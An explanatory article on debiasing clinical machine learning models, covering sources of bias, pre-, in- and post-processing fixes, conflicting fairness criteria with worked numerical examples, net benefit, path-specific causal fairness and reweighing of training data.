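# Debiasing machine learning models, and whether the fixes work in medicine

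## Where unfair predictions come from and where a fix can act

Debiasing means changing a machine learning model, its training data or its outputs so that it treats groups of people more equally. Researchers developed many of the techniques on data about loan applicants, job candidates and criminal defendants. Medicine now has similar models that estimate a patient's risk of disease or read scans, as well as language models that summarise notes and sort patients by urgency. Whether a technique helps a clinical model depends first on why that model is unfair.

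A predictive model learns from labelled records. Each record holds inputs, such as age, blood results and earlier diagnoses, and a label that states whether the patient had the disease. A training algorithm compares the model's predictions with the labels and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error over all the records. The finished model gives each new patient a risk score, and its users choose a threshold above which it flags the patient for a test or a treatment. This procedure includes no measure of fairness. A group that supplies 5% of the records has little effect on the average error, and wrong labels influence the model just as correct ones do.

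A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex, race or age band, over which unequal treatment is a concern. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) measured discrimination as the difference in a model's error between such groups. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between groups.

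### Reading the errors from a table

A hypothetical model screens two groups of 1,000 patients each for a disease. In group A, 200 patients are ill, and in group B, 100 are, so the groups' base rates (the share of patients who are ill) are 20% and 10%. The model flags 320 patients in A, of whom 160 are ill, and 160 patients in B, of whom 80 are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
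| Ill and not flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Well and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Well and not flagged | 640 | 820 |
| Sensitivity (share of the ill whom the model flags) | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value (share of the flagged who are ill) | 160/320 = 50% | 80/160 = 50% |
| False positive rate (share of the well whom the model flags) | 160/800 = 20% | 80/900 = 8.9% |

In both groups, an ill patient is equally likely to be detected, and a flagged patient is equally likely to be ill. But a healthy patient in group A is more than twice as likely as a healthy patient in group B to face a needless follow-up. Whether that makes the model unfair depends on the fairness criterion, and the usual criteria conflict when the groups have different base rates of illness.

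The table also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose another 50 patients in group B are ill but have no recorded diagnosis, and the model flags 10 of them. The table counts those 10 as false alarms and the other 40 as correctly not flagged. True sensitivity in group B is then 90 out of 150, or 60%, but an audit based on the records would still put it at 80%.

### Four sources of bias

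Researchers focus most on who is represented in the data. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, attributed 38% of the bias problems in the studies it covered to data representation and 19% to labels. These figures reflect the problems researchers report, which may not be the ones that cause the most harm.

The standard clinical example of too few records comes from chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models on different proportions of male and female patients, keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease fixed. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. With a 25/75 split, the average score for the minority sex was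 already significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balancing the set did not significantly lower the score for the other sex.

More records do not always help, though. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Their chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. Their skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source. They propose that the difference depends on how the pre-trained model, the general-purpose network that developers adapt to a clinical task, represents the groups. If its representations of two groups overlap, training on one also improves performance on the other, but if they are far apart, the model needs examples from each. How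 scarce a group was in the original data did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from more examples.

Sometimes a group's cases are harder to predict. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline breast tumours on MRI scans, using 349 patients from each of three age bands. The model still did worse on patients aged 40 or under, whose tumours were larger and more varied. Matching the numbers of easy and hard cases across the age bands barely changed the gap.

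Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell such situations apart. They split the expected gap between groups A and B into three differences:

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (M_A − M_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

V is variance, the error that arises because the model depends on which patients were sampled; more records reduce it. M is misfit (bias, in the statistical sense), the error of a model too rigid to follow the pattern in that group; a more flexible model reduces it. N is noise, the part of the outcome that the available inputs cannot predict. If the groups differ in noise, only new kinds of measurement can close the gap without adding error somewhere. Noise and misfit are hard to estimate separately in practice, so the formula is more useful for planning what data to collect than for determining exactly how much each source of error contributes.

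More records of the same kind don't help when the label measures the wrong thing. The best-known example is an American algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Diagnosis codes can fail in the same way. UK Biobank, a large British research study, tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. No diagnosis was recorded for 19% of participants with blood values in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia. The researchers then had models choose which people without a diagnosis to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood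 tests.

Among participants with anaemia-range values, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of the condition, compared with 36% of white participants. A developer who assumed that the records understate illness in the minority group would have corrected this label in the wrong direction. A single abnormal value is also weaker evidence than a diagnosis. When the study remeasured 452 people whose anaemia-range result was still missing from their records, only 26% were still in that range.

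Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups, and it distorts both the model and the audit. Parikh and colleagues had tumour outlines from both expert radiologists and software. The gap in their model's performance between age groups looked 40% larger when they judged it against the software's outlines than against the experts'. When they trained the model on the software's outlines instead, the true gap widened by 66%.

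Such labels do more damage when the model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, took several medical image collections and relabelled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy. Accuracy did not drop significantly where the images revealed group membership only weakly, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. The mislabelled group suffered most where the images clearly revealed group membership, as chest X-rays do for sex, because the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for that group.

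Unequal measurement affects a model's inputs. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen from light passing through tissue, are a well-documented example. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five devices from an NHS home-monitoring scheme on 903 intensive-care patients in England, comparing the readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. This difference matters near a threshold. When the true level was 92% or below, the devices showed a reassuring figure above 94% in 7.6–62.2% of measurements for darker skin and 1.2–26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the device. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that errors of this kind enter the health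 records that developers use to build models. A model can therefore receive different readings for two patients who are equally short of oxygen.

A shortcut is a correlation in the training data that a model relies on even though the correlation has no clinical basis. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their models gave higher scores to X-rays with drains whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. Such a model detects treatment and is least useful for untreated patients, who need it most. Drains were also more common in men than in women in parts of the data, so the shortcut led to a performance gap between the sexes. The models' AUROC differed significantly between men and women on a test set with the natural mix of drains, but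 not once the researchers equalised the share of drains. By contrast, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested classifiers built on MedCLIP, a pre-trained medical image model, and reported no notable difference between the sexes on one dataset, where AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

These sources can produce the same pattern in the data. In the worked example, group A's base rate is twice group B's. The disease may really be twice as common in A, or patients in B may have had less access to the clinic that collected the data. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch* that no analysis of the dataset alone can tell such cases apart, and that they need opposite remedies. Choosing the right remedy therefore requires knowing how the records were produced. If the difference is real, as with age and Alzheimer's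 disease, the model should use it, and forcing the model to ignore age makes its predictions worse. If the difference comes from unequal access to care, the model should not reproduce it in its predictions.

### Where a fix can act

Debiasing methods can act at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling records or giving some of them more weight. In-processing changes the training procedure, often by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the error that the algorithm minimises. Post-processing changes the model's outputs but not the model itself, for instance by using a separate threshold for each group. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 papers and found 123 that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some using more than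 one. De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues note in *Fairness in machine learning* that post-processing needs no access to the training data. It may therefore be the only option for a hospital that bought its model from a vendor.

| Source of bias | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few records | Yes, by adding new records; repeating old ones adds no information | Partly, by giving the group's errors more weight | Can move the group's threshold, but cannot rank its patients better |
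| Wrong label | Only by relabelling from a better measurement | Not if the penalty relies on the same label | Not if the adjustment relies on the same label |
| Unequal measurement | Yes, by measuring again or correcting the readings | Partly, if the records show whose readings are off | Can offset a constant error, but cannot restore lost information |
| Shortcut | Yes, if someone has marked it in the training data | Yes, on the same condition | Sometimes, if someone also marks it for each new patient |

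Wrong labels are the hardest problem in the table to fix, because most methods use the label to decide what counts as an error. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* simulated errors in one group's labels. However much error was added, the model's predicted risks still matched the distorted labels, so an audit against those labels would have found nothing wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation (2026)* reports a similar failure for in-processing. On face images with deliberately distorted outlines for one group, fairness penalties and adversarial training (which penalizes a model for encoding group membership) brought little or no improvement.

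A fix can do more about unequal measurement, though less than it may seem. A clinic could set a higher alarm threshold for patients with darker skin, but a single correction would be wrong for many of them because the oximeters' error varied with the device and the true oxygen level. Correcting for the device may not be possible either, since a health record may not state which one took the reading. When a disease looks different in scans from different groups because of how or when those groups were scanned, Jones and colleagues see no general remedy except better data.

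Post-processing leaves the cause of bias in place when the labels are at fault, but it can counter a shortcut. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the common complaint that it doesn't address the cause, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) provides the counterexample for shortcuts. A model trained on data where most patients with drains are ill learns a high starting risk for anyone with a drain. Kina and Petersen's correction rescales the scores of patients with and without drains as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without are ill in the training data, scores of 75% and 25% that reflect only those shares both become 50%, and only the evidence in the rest of the image still separates the patients. On X-rays where the drain pointed to the wrong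 diagnosis, AUROC rose from 0.23, far worse than guessing, to 0.73.

The tradeoff was that performance fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on X-rays where the drain suggested the correct diagnosis. Most of that drop comes from removing an advantage the model should never have had, but the model would look worse to a hospital that checked only the headline accuracy. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and the test set held only 100 images.

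A method that suits one source of bias can be the wrong choice for another. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions (2026)* compared five methods on simulated data with different biases built in, and none was best in every case. One method ranked well when the labels were biased but worst when an input was measured with bias.

### Three questions inside "does it transfer?"

People who ask whether a debiasing technique transfers to medicine may be asking any of three questions, and a yes to one is not evidence of a yes to the others.

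Domain transfer is the move to another field, such as from credit to clinical risk. Hort and colleagues covered only classifiers for tabular data, and they warn that results on the public datasets researchers favour might not hold in real applications. Some difficulties are the same in both fields, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a hospital never sees the result of a test that nobody ordered. But some solutions do not carry over to medicine. One well-known form of post-processing equalises error rates by changing some people's predictions at random, and Chen and colleagues call this ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

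Site transfer is the move to another institution. The obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Suppose the screening model moves to a hospital where the base rate in group A is 10% instead of 20%, and the model's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. Of 1,000 patients in group A, it now flags 80 who are ill and 180 who are well, so its positive predictive value falls from 50% to 31%. The value in group B is still 50%, so the two groups are no longer equal on this measure, even though the model is unchanged. Shortcuts also vary between datasets. In one of the two X-ray collections that Olesen and colleagues studied, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, against 42.8% of women. In the other, these shares were almost identical, but the share with a drain differed by sex among patients without a collapsed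 lung, so a correction fitted to one collection would miss the problem in the other.

Task transfer is the move to another kind of output, especially from prediction to written text. A language model that sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent still produces a decision, so its results can be counted in the same table. A summary of a patient's record can leave out a symptom, soften a complaint or describe the same history in a more doubtful tone. These differences don't fit the table, and a summary has no threshold to adjust. Researchers have to define what counts as an error in a summary before they can compare error rates between groups.

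## Choosing a fairness criterion when the criteria conflict

A fairness criterion requires some quantity to be equal across protected groups. The hypothetical screening model has the same sensitivity in both groups but a higher false positive rate in group A, so it meets some criteria and fails others. Anyone who wants to debias it has to decide first which of these rates matters, because equalizing one rate can make another unequal.

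### Six criteria and where each goes wrong

De Bodt and colleagues list 19 criteria in their survey. The table gives the six that matter most here. G is the patient's group, Y is 1 if the patient is ill, F is 1 if the model flags the patient, and S is the risk score.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients flagged | P(F=1 given G=A) = P(F=1 given G=B) |
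| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | P(F=1 given Y=1, G=A) = P(F=1 given Y=1, G=B) |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | P(F=1 given Y=y, G=A) = P(F=1 given Y=y, G=B), for y = 0 and y = 1 |
| Equal positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | P(Y=1 given F=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 given F=1, G=B) |
| Calibration within groups | Predicted and observed risk, in each group | P(Y=1 given S=s, G=g) = s, for every score s and group g |
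| Counterfactual fairness | A patient's prediction in the actual and the imagined group | P(F=1 if G were A, given the patient's data) = P(F=1 if G were B, given the patient's data) |

Demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, a model that flags exactly the ill patients flags the two groups at different rates and so fails the criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that a bank could meet the criterion by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that demographic parity has the practical advantage of not needing a reliable record of who was truly ill.

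Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives that a perfect model always satisfies. Equal opportunity does not count false alarms, so a model would satisfy it if it found 80% of cancers in both groups but sent healthy patients for biopsy five times as often in one group as in the other.

Equalized odds takes those false alarms into account, but a model can violate it even when its risk estimates are all correct. Suppose every patient's true risk of a disease is either 5% or 40%, and the model estimates each patient's risk correctly and flags anyone above 20%. Group C has 400 high-risk patients out of 1,000, and group D has 100 out of 1,000. The model flags 160 of the 190 patients who turn out to be ill in group C, and 40 of the 85 in group D. Sensitivity is therefore 84% in group C and 47% in group D, and the false positive rates are 30% and 7%. To equalise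 both measures across the groups, the clinic would have to flag some patients in D with a 5% risk or pass over some in C with a 40% risk.

The model in this example satisfies equal positive predictive value, at 40% in both groups, even though it misses more than half of the ill patients in group D, because the criterion doesn't count missed cases. A model can also violate the criterion when all its scores are accurate. If the flagged patients in one group mostly have risks near 60% and those in the other mostly have risks near 25%, the groups' positive predictive values differ even though the model applied the same threshold to both.

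A model can be calibrated within groups and still be uninformative about one of them. If a model gave everyone in group B of the screening example a score of 10%, it would be calibrated for that group, since 10% of them are ill. With a threshold of 15%, it would flag none of them. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) compare this to redlining, in which a bank refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods. The bank could score applicants on neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes, and its scores could be calibrated even as it refused creditworthy minority applicants.

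Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, a criterion for individuals, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. In the definition given in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the comparison holds fixed only the background factors that group membership doesn't cause. Everything that membership does cause may change, so changing only the "sex" field in a record and rerunning the model is a different test. If age were the protected attribute, an Alzheimer's model would have to give an 80-year-old the same risk it would have given them if they were 50.

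If the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, a counterfactually fair model must also flag both groups at the same rate, as demographic parity requires. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) raises this objection. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which imagined worlds are the relevant comparison, and the data don't determine that choice.

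### Why a model cannot satisfy them all

Simple counting shows the conflict between equal error rates and equal positive predictive value. Take a group of N patients with base rate p. It contains pN ill patients, and the model flags TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the sensitivity. If a share PPV of all flagged patients are ill, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every ill patient flagged. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N healthy patients gives the false positive rate:

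FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Both groups in the screening example have a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 50%, so only the first factor differs:

- Group A: 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.8 = 8.9%

Retraining cannot remove this gap in false positive rates while sensitivity and positive predictive value stay equal across the groups. If the hospital requires a false positive rate of 8.9% in both groups, it could keep sensitivity at 80%, but the positive predictive value would then rise to 69% in group A and stay at 50% in group B. Or it could keep both positive predictive values at 50%, but sensitivity in group A would then fall to 36%, and the model would miss 129 of the 200 ill patients there instead of 40.

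Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating had about the same positive predictive value for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with those base rates, equal predictive values and equal sensitivity would already make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

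Chouldechova's identity applies at a single threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. It concerns three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who have the outcome equals that score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
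- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three criteria only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a doctor's judgement.

The proof needs only averages. Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y the average score of ill patients. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. With base rates of 20% and 10%, this gives two equations:

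0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy patient scores 0 and every ill patient scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. One of them gives every patient the base rate as their score, so a model can meet all the conditions without being useful.

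Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because calibrated scores average 20% in one group and 10% in the other, so their distributions cannot match. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a broader result, that no finite list of satisfied criteria certifies a model as fair. Whenever the two groups' data differ in any way, some comparison outside the list will reveal a difference, even if the base rates are equal. However, the proof counts every difference between the groups as potential unfairness, including a difference in average age, and many such differences are harmless in a clinic.

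### Meeting the criteria approximately

One reply is that fairness doesn't require exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps between groups of up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value. They found many combinations of rates that met all three limits when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. More combinations met the limits when base rates were near the middle of the scale, at 40% and 50%, than when they were 10% and 20%, and many diseases are rarer than that.

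The screening model fails this test, with a gap of 11 points between the groups' false positive rates. A more accurate model could pass. If the positive predictive value rose to 70% in both groups and sensitivity stayed at 80%, the false positive rates would be 8.6% and 3.8%, a gap of 4.8 points. Yet healthy patients in group A would still be more than twice as likely as those in group B to have a needless follow-up. A tolerance set in percentage points becomes easier to meet as false positives become rarer, even if the ratio between the groups' rates stays the same.

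Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real datasets. In one, from a diabetes hospital in Bangladesh, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, and a solution existed only if the model selected 5–10% of patients. For two of the Ukrainian school exams they studied, some group comparisons had no solution. Their search used the true outcomes to choose people, so it shows that a suitable set of people exists, but a model that sees only the inputs may not be able to find it.

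Smola and Smola calculate how much inequality is unavoidable when a model aims for both demographic parity and equalized odds. The gap in flag rates plus the larger of the gaps in sensitivity (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by either group's TPR − FPR, which measures how informative the model is. For the screening model, this minimum is about 7 points and the actual total is 27. Its designers could therefore reduce these gaps a good deal without making the model less informative, but they would have to accept unequal positive predictive values.

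### When the base rates truly differ

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue instead that if risk really differs between groups, an accurate model should produce unequal error rates. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they help, and then applying one threshold to everyone. In the example of groups C and D, this policy flags everyone with a 40% risk and nobody with a 5% risk. The error rates differ only because the groups contain different numbers of high-risk people.

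The argument also counts against hiding group membership from a model. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Hiding the attribute also may not bring flag rates closer together. A 2026 review describes a study of glaucoma surgery predictions in which the gap in flag rates between the sexes was 0.134 when the model lacked the protected attributes and 0.038 when it had them.

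The weak point of this reply is the word "truly". Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest records can overstate risk for minorities whom the police arrest more often for the same offence, and that this has no easy correction. Label bias in medical records raises the same problem. Using a single threshold also means assuming that a flag brings the same benefit and harm to patients in every group. The reply is convincing when a clinic confirms the disease in the same way for everyone, but much less so when the label depends on who got tested.

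Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argues that a lack of calibration between groups is unfair in some cases but not in others, so examples of either kind do not generalise. A convincing example from bail hearings therefore doesn't show which criterion a hospital should use.

### Comparing net benefit instead

A third reply is to compare what the model's decisions achieve for each group. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, give the usual formula for net benefit:

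net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

The weight w is the odds at the chosen risk threshold t, or t/(1 − t). A clinic that acts at a 20% risk has a weight of 0.25, so it would accept four false alarms to find one ill patient. At that threshold, the screening model's net benefit is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 in group A and 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 in group B. This is equivalent to finding 120 ill people per 1,000 patients in group A and 60 per 1,000 in group B, with no false alarms.

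Group A benefits twice as much because it has twice as many ill patients to find, so equal net benefit would be the wrong target. Dividing each group's net benefit by its base rate gives 60% of the achievable maximum in both groups. Comparing two models within the same group is more useful, because it shows whether a proposed fix leaves that group better or worse off. Matos and colleagues describe a study that made this comparison for type 2 diabetes in 477,558 UK Biobank participants. At a threshold of 15% risk, models that used ethnicity had a higher net benefit for Asian and Black participants than a model that left it out.

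Net benefit reduces a chain of decisions to one weight. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) modelled the whole chain for UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. A child whose estimated risk is above 2% gets a catheter to collect urine, and a child whose risk is above 5% after the urine test gets antibiotics. The calculator's developers had removed race as an input and added the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever.

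This change significantly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children. It also changed many decisions. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Of 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, fell slightly, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in utility between the groups shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

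Anderson and colleagues conclude that improving parity in predictions did not improve parity in outcomes. But the comparison included fewer than 300 children, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It also based its utilities on the dollar costs of care, while a family might give more weight to a painful procedure or a missed infection. The study shows that the two kinds of fairness can diverge, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

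### Separating acceptable from unacceptable causes

Except for counterfactual fairness, the criteria in the table use only group, outcome and prediction. Hardt and colleagues showed that two situations can look identical in these data but have different causes, one of which people would call fair and the other unfair. Path-specific causal fairness is meant to distinguish them by splitting the link between group and outcome into separate routes, only some of which a developer may accept.

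Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to health records in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*. They sort the variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators and confounders. Mediators are variables that the attribute affects and that in turn affect the outcome, and they treat the diagnoses, drugs and test results in the clinical record as mediators. Confounders are background variables linked to both the attribute and the outcome. Here they are other demographic facts, existing illnesses and how often the person sees a doctor.

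Suppose the attribute is sex and the outcome is a recorded heart attack. The direct effect is the change in outcome if the patient's sex changed but the clinical record stayed as it was. It could capture doctors who diagnose women less often than men with the same findings. The indirect effect is the change if sex stayed the same but the clinical record became what it would have been for the other sex. The spurious effect is the part of the association that comes from the confounders. In symbols, with Y(g, W) for the outcome under sex g and record W, and W(g) for the record that sex g would produce:

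direct effect = E[Y(b, W(a))] − E[Y(a, W(a))]

indirect effect = E[Y(a, W(b))] − E[Y(a, W(a))]

A developer who considers the direct route unfair can penalise the model for reproducing it and leave the other routes alone. This is more practical than full counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues' method for achieving that trains a model only on variables that the protected attribute doesn't influence, and Kashyap and colleagues note that the attribute could influence most variables in health records.

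The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The four sets must be correct, and the confounders must capture the shared background causes. Visit frequency, which Kashyap and colleagues use as a stand-in for access to care and trust in it, is a doubtful confounder. If discrimination makes members of one group avoid doctors, visit frequency is partly a result of group membership, and the method would count some of that harm as spurious. The data must also contain comparable patients from both groups, or the model has to extrapolate what their records would have looked like.

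Treating the whole clinical record as a single mediator also combines different influences into one indirect effect. Sex can change a record through biology, which a model should use, and through undertesting, which it should not reproduce. Separating the two would require the detailed causal knowledge that the simplified framework avoids. In simulations with 500 or more clinical features, the estimates of the direct and indirect effects also had large errors until the researchers reduced the number of features. In their four case studies, methods designed for causal fairness did not always do better than leaving some inputs out.

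### What researchers use for clinical models

Matos and colleagues screened 820 records published between 2014 and 2024, extracted 63 fairness metrics from 42 studies, and judged when each metric is worth using. Only 19 came from work on health care, and only one, net benefit by subgroup, measured clinical usefulness. Thirty-three depended on a decision threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason.

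| Metric | Rating | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Only if risk does not differ between groups and the flag rate matters |
| Demographic parity among patients with the same legitimate risk factor | Recommended on a condition | The factor must not interact with the protected attribute |
| Equal sensitivity or equal false positive rate | Use with caution | Report both, at a relevant threshold |
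| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two rates |
| Equal positive predictive value | Use with caution | Report with the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are well |
| Equal calibration | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure such as AUROC |
| Equal AUROC | Recommended on a condition | Pair with a measure of calibration |
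| Net benefit by subgroup | Recommended on a condition | Needs a clear clinical rationale |

The reviewers object to equalized odds because it merges two error rates into one measure, but they still consider it informative to report the rates side by side. The condition on AUROC matters because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Halving every score in one group would leave that group's AUROC unchanged but could push many of its patients below a treatment threshold.

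These ratings are expert judgements, which the reviewers did not test in simulations or on patient data. The reviewers also excluded causal criteria that need counterfactual predictions. They recommend setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group and reporting confidence intervals, which studies rarely do even though some groups are small. Requiring only equality can reward levelling down, which closes a gap by making results worse for one group without helping another.

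Current practice falls short of this advice. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of clinical studies, found that 68% of the group fairness metrics were comparisons of performance, such as accuracy and sensitivity, and that researchers assessed calibration only nine times. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness metric.

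### Matching the criterion to the clinical use

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice of metric a policy choice, because the trade-offs differ between uses such as critical-care triage and screening. Whoever chooses needs to know what happens to patients the model flags and to those it misses.

In screening, a flag usually leads to a further test, while a missed case may go untreated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore suggests equal false negative rates, which is the same as equal sensitivity. Anderson and colleagues chose equal sensitivity for UTICalc for this reason. The false positive rate matters more when the follow-up is more harmful. For example, a biopsy can injure a healthy patient, whereas a repeat blood test does little harm.

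When doctors compare a risk score with a fixed threshold, calibration within groups is the first priority. American guidelines on heart disease use 10-year risks of 7.5% and 20% to guide treatment. If a model predicts a 6% risk for patients in one group whose true risk is 9%, they may miss treatment that patients at the same risk in another group receive. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives everyone their group's average risk can also be calibrated, so sensitivity or net benefit at the treatment threshold is a useful second check.

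Rationing a scarce service is harder because giving one patient a place denies it to another. Suppose a prevention programme has 250 places for groups C and D, which together have 500 patients with a 40% risk of becoming ill. A lottery among the 500 gives each a 50% chance of a place. On average, 200 places go to group C and 50 to group D, and the programme reaches 100 people who would become ill. But sensitivity is 42% in C and 24% in D.

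Equal sensitivity would require about 173 places for C and 77 for D. The programme would still reach 100 people who would become ill, but a high-risk patient in C would have a 43% chance of a place, compared with 77% in D. Demographic parity would give each group 125 places. Since D has only 100 high-risk patients, 25 of its places would go to people with a 5% risk, and the programme would reach about 91 rather than 100 people who would become ill.

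This favours the lottery if the risk estimates are accurate. If group D has fewer recorded high-risk patients because its members rarely see a doctor, some of those recorded at 5% have a much higher risk, and the lottery excludes them. Matos and colleagues advise using metrics that don't rely on the outcome label when that label may reflect unequal access to care. An unequal share of places would give the hospital a reason to test a sample of group D's low-scoring patients before allocating the places, though it would not prove that the programme was unfair.

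## Changing the training data

Some pre-processing methods make the recorded outcome equally common in every group, while others delete an input or replace the label. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) point out in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that all of them work with any type of model. Their survey covers 33 debiasing methods, of which researchers had tested 32 on a census dataset about income and only two on a health dataset.

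### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each record a weight so that, in the weighted data, group membership carries no information about the label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, define the weight as:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if illness were equally common in both groups, and the denominator is the actual share. In the screening example, each group supplies half of the 2,000 records, and 15% of all patients are ill.

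| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 200 | 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.75 | 150 |
| Group A, healthy | 800 | 0.5 × 0.85 / 0.40 = 1.0625 | 850 |
| Group B, ill | 100 | 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.05 = 1.5 | 150 |
| Group B, healthy | 900 | 0.5 × 0.85 / 0.45 = 0.944 | 850 |

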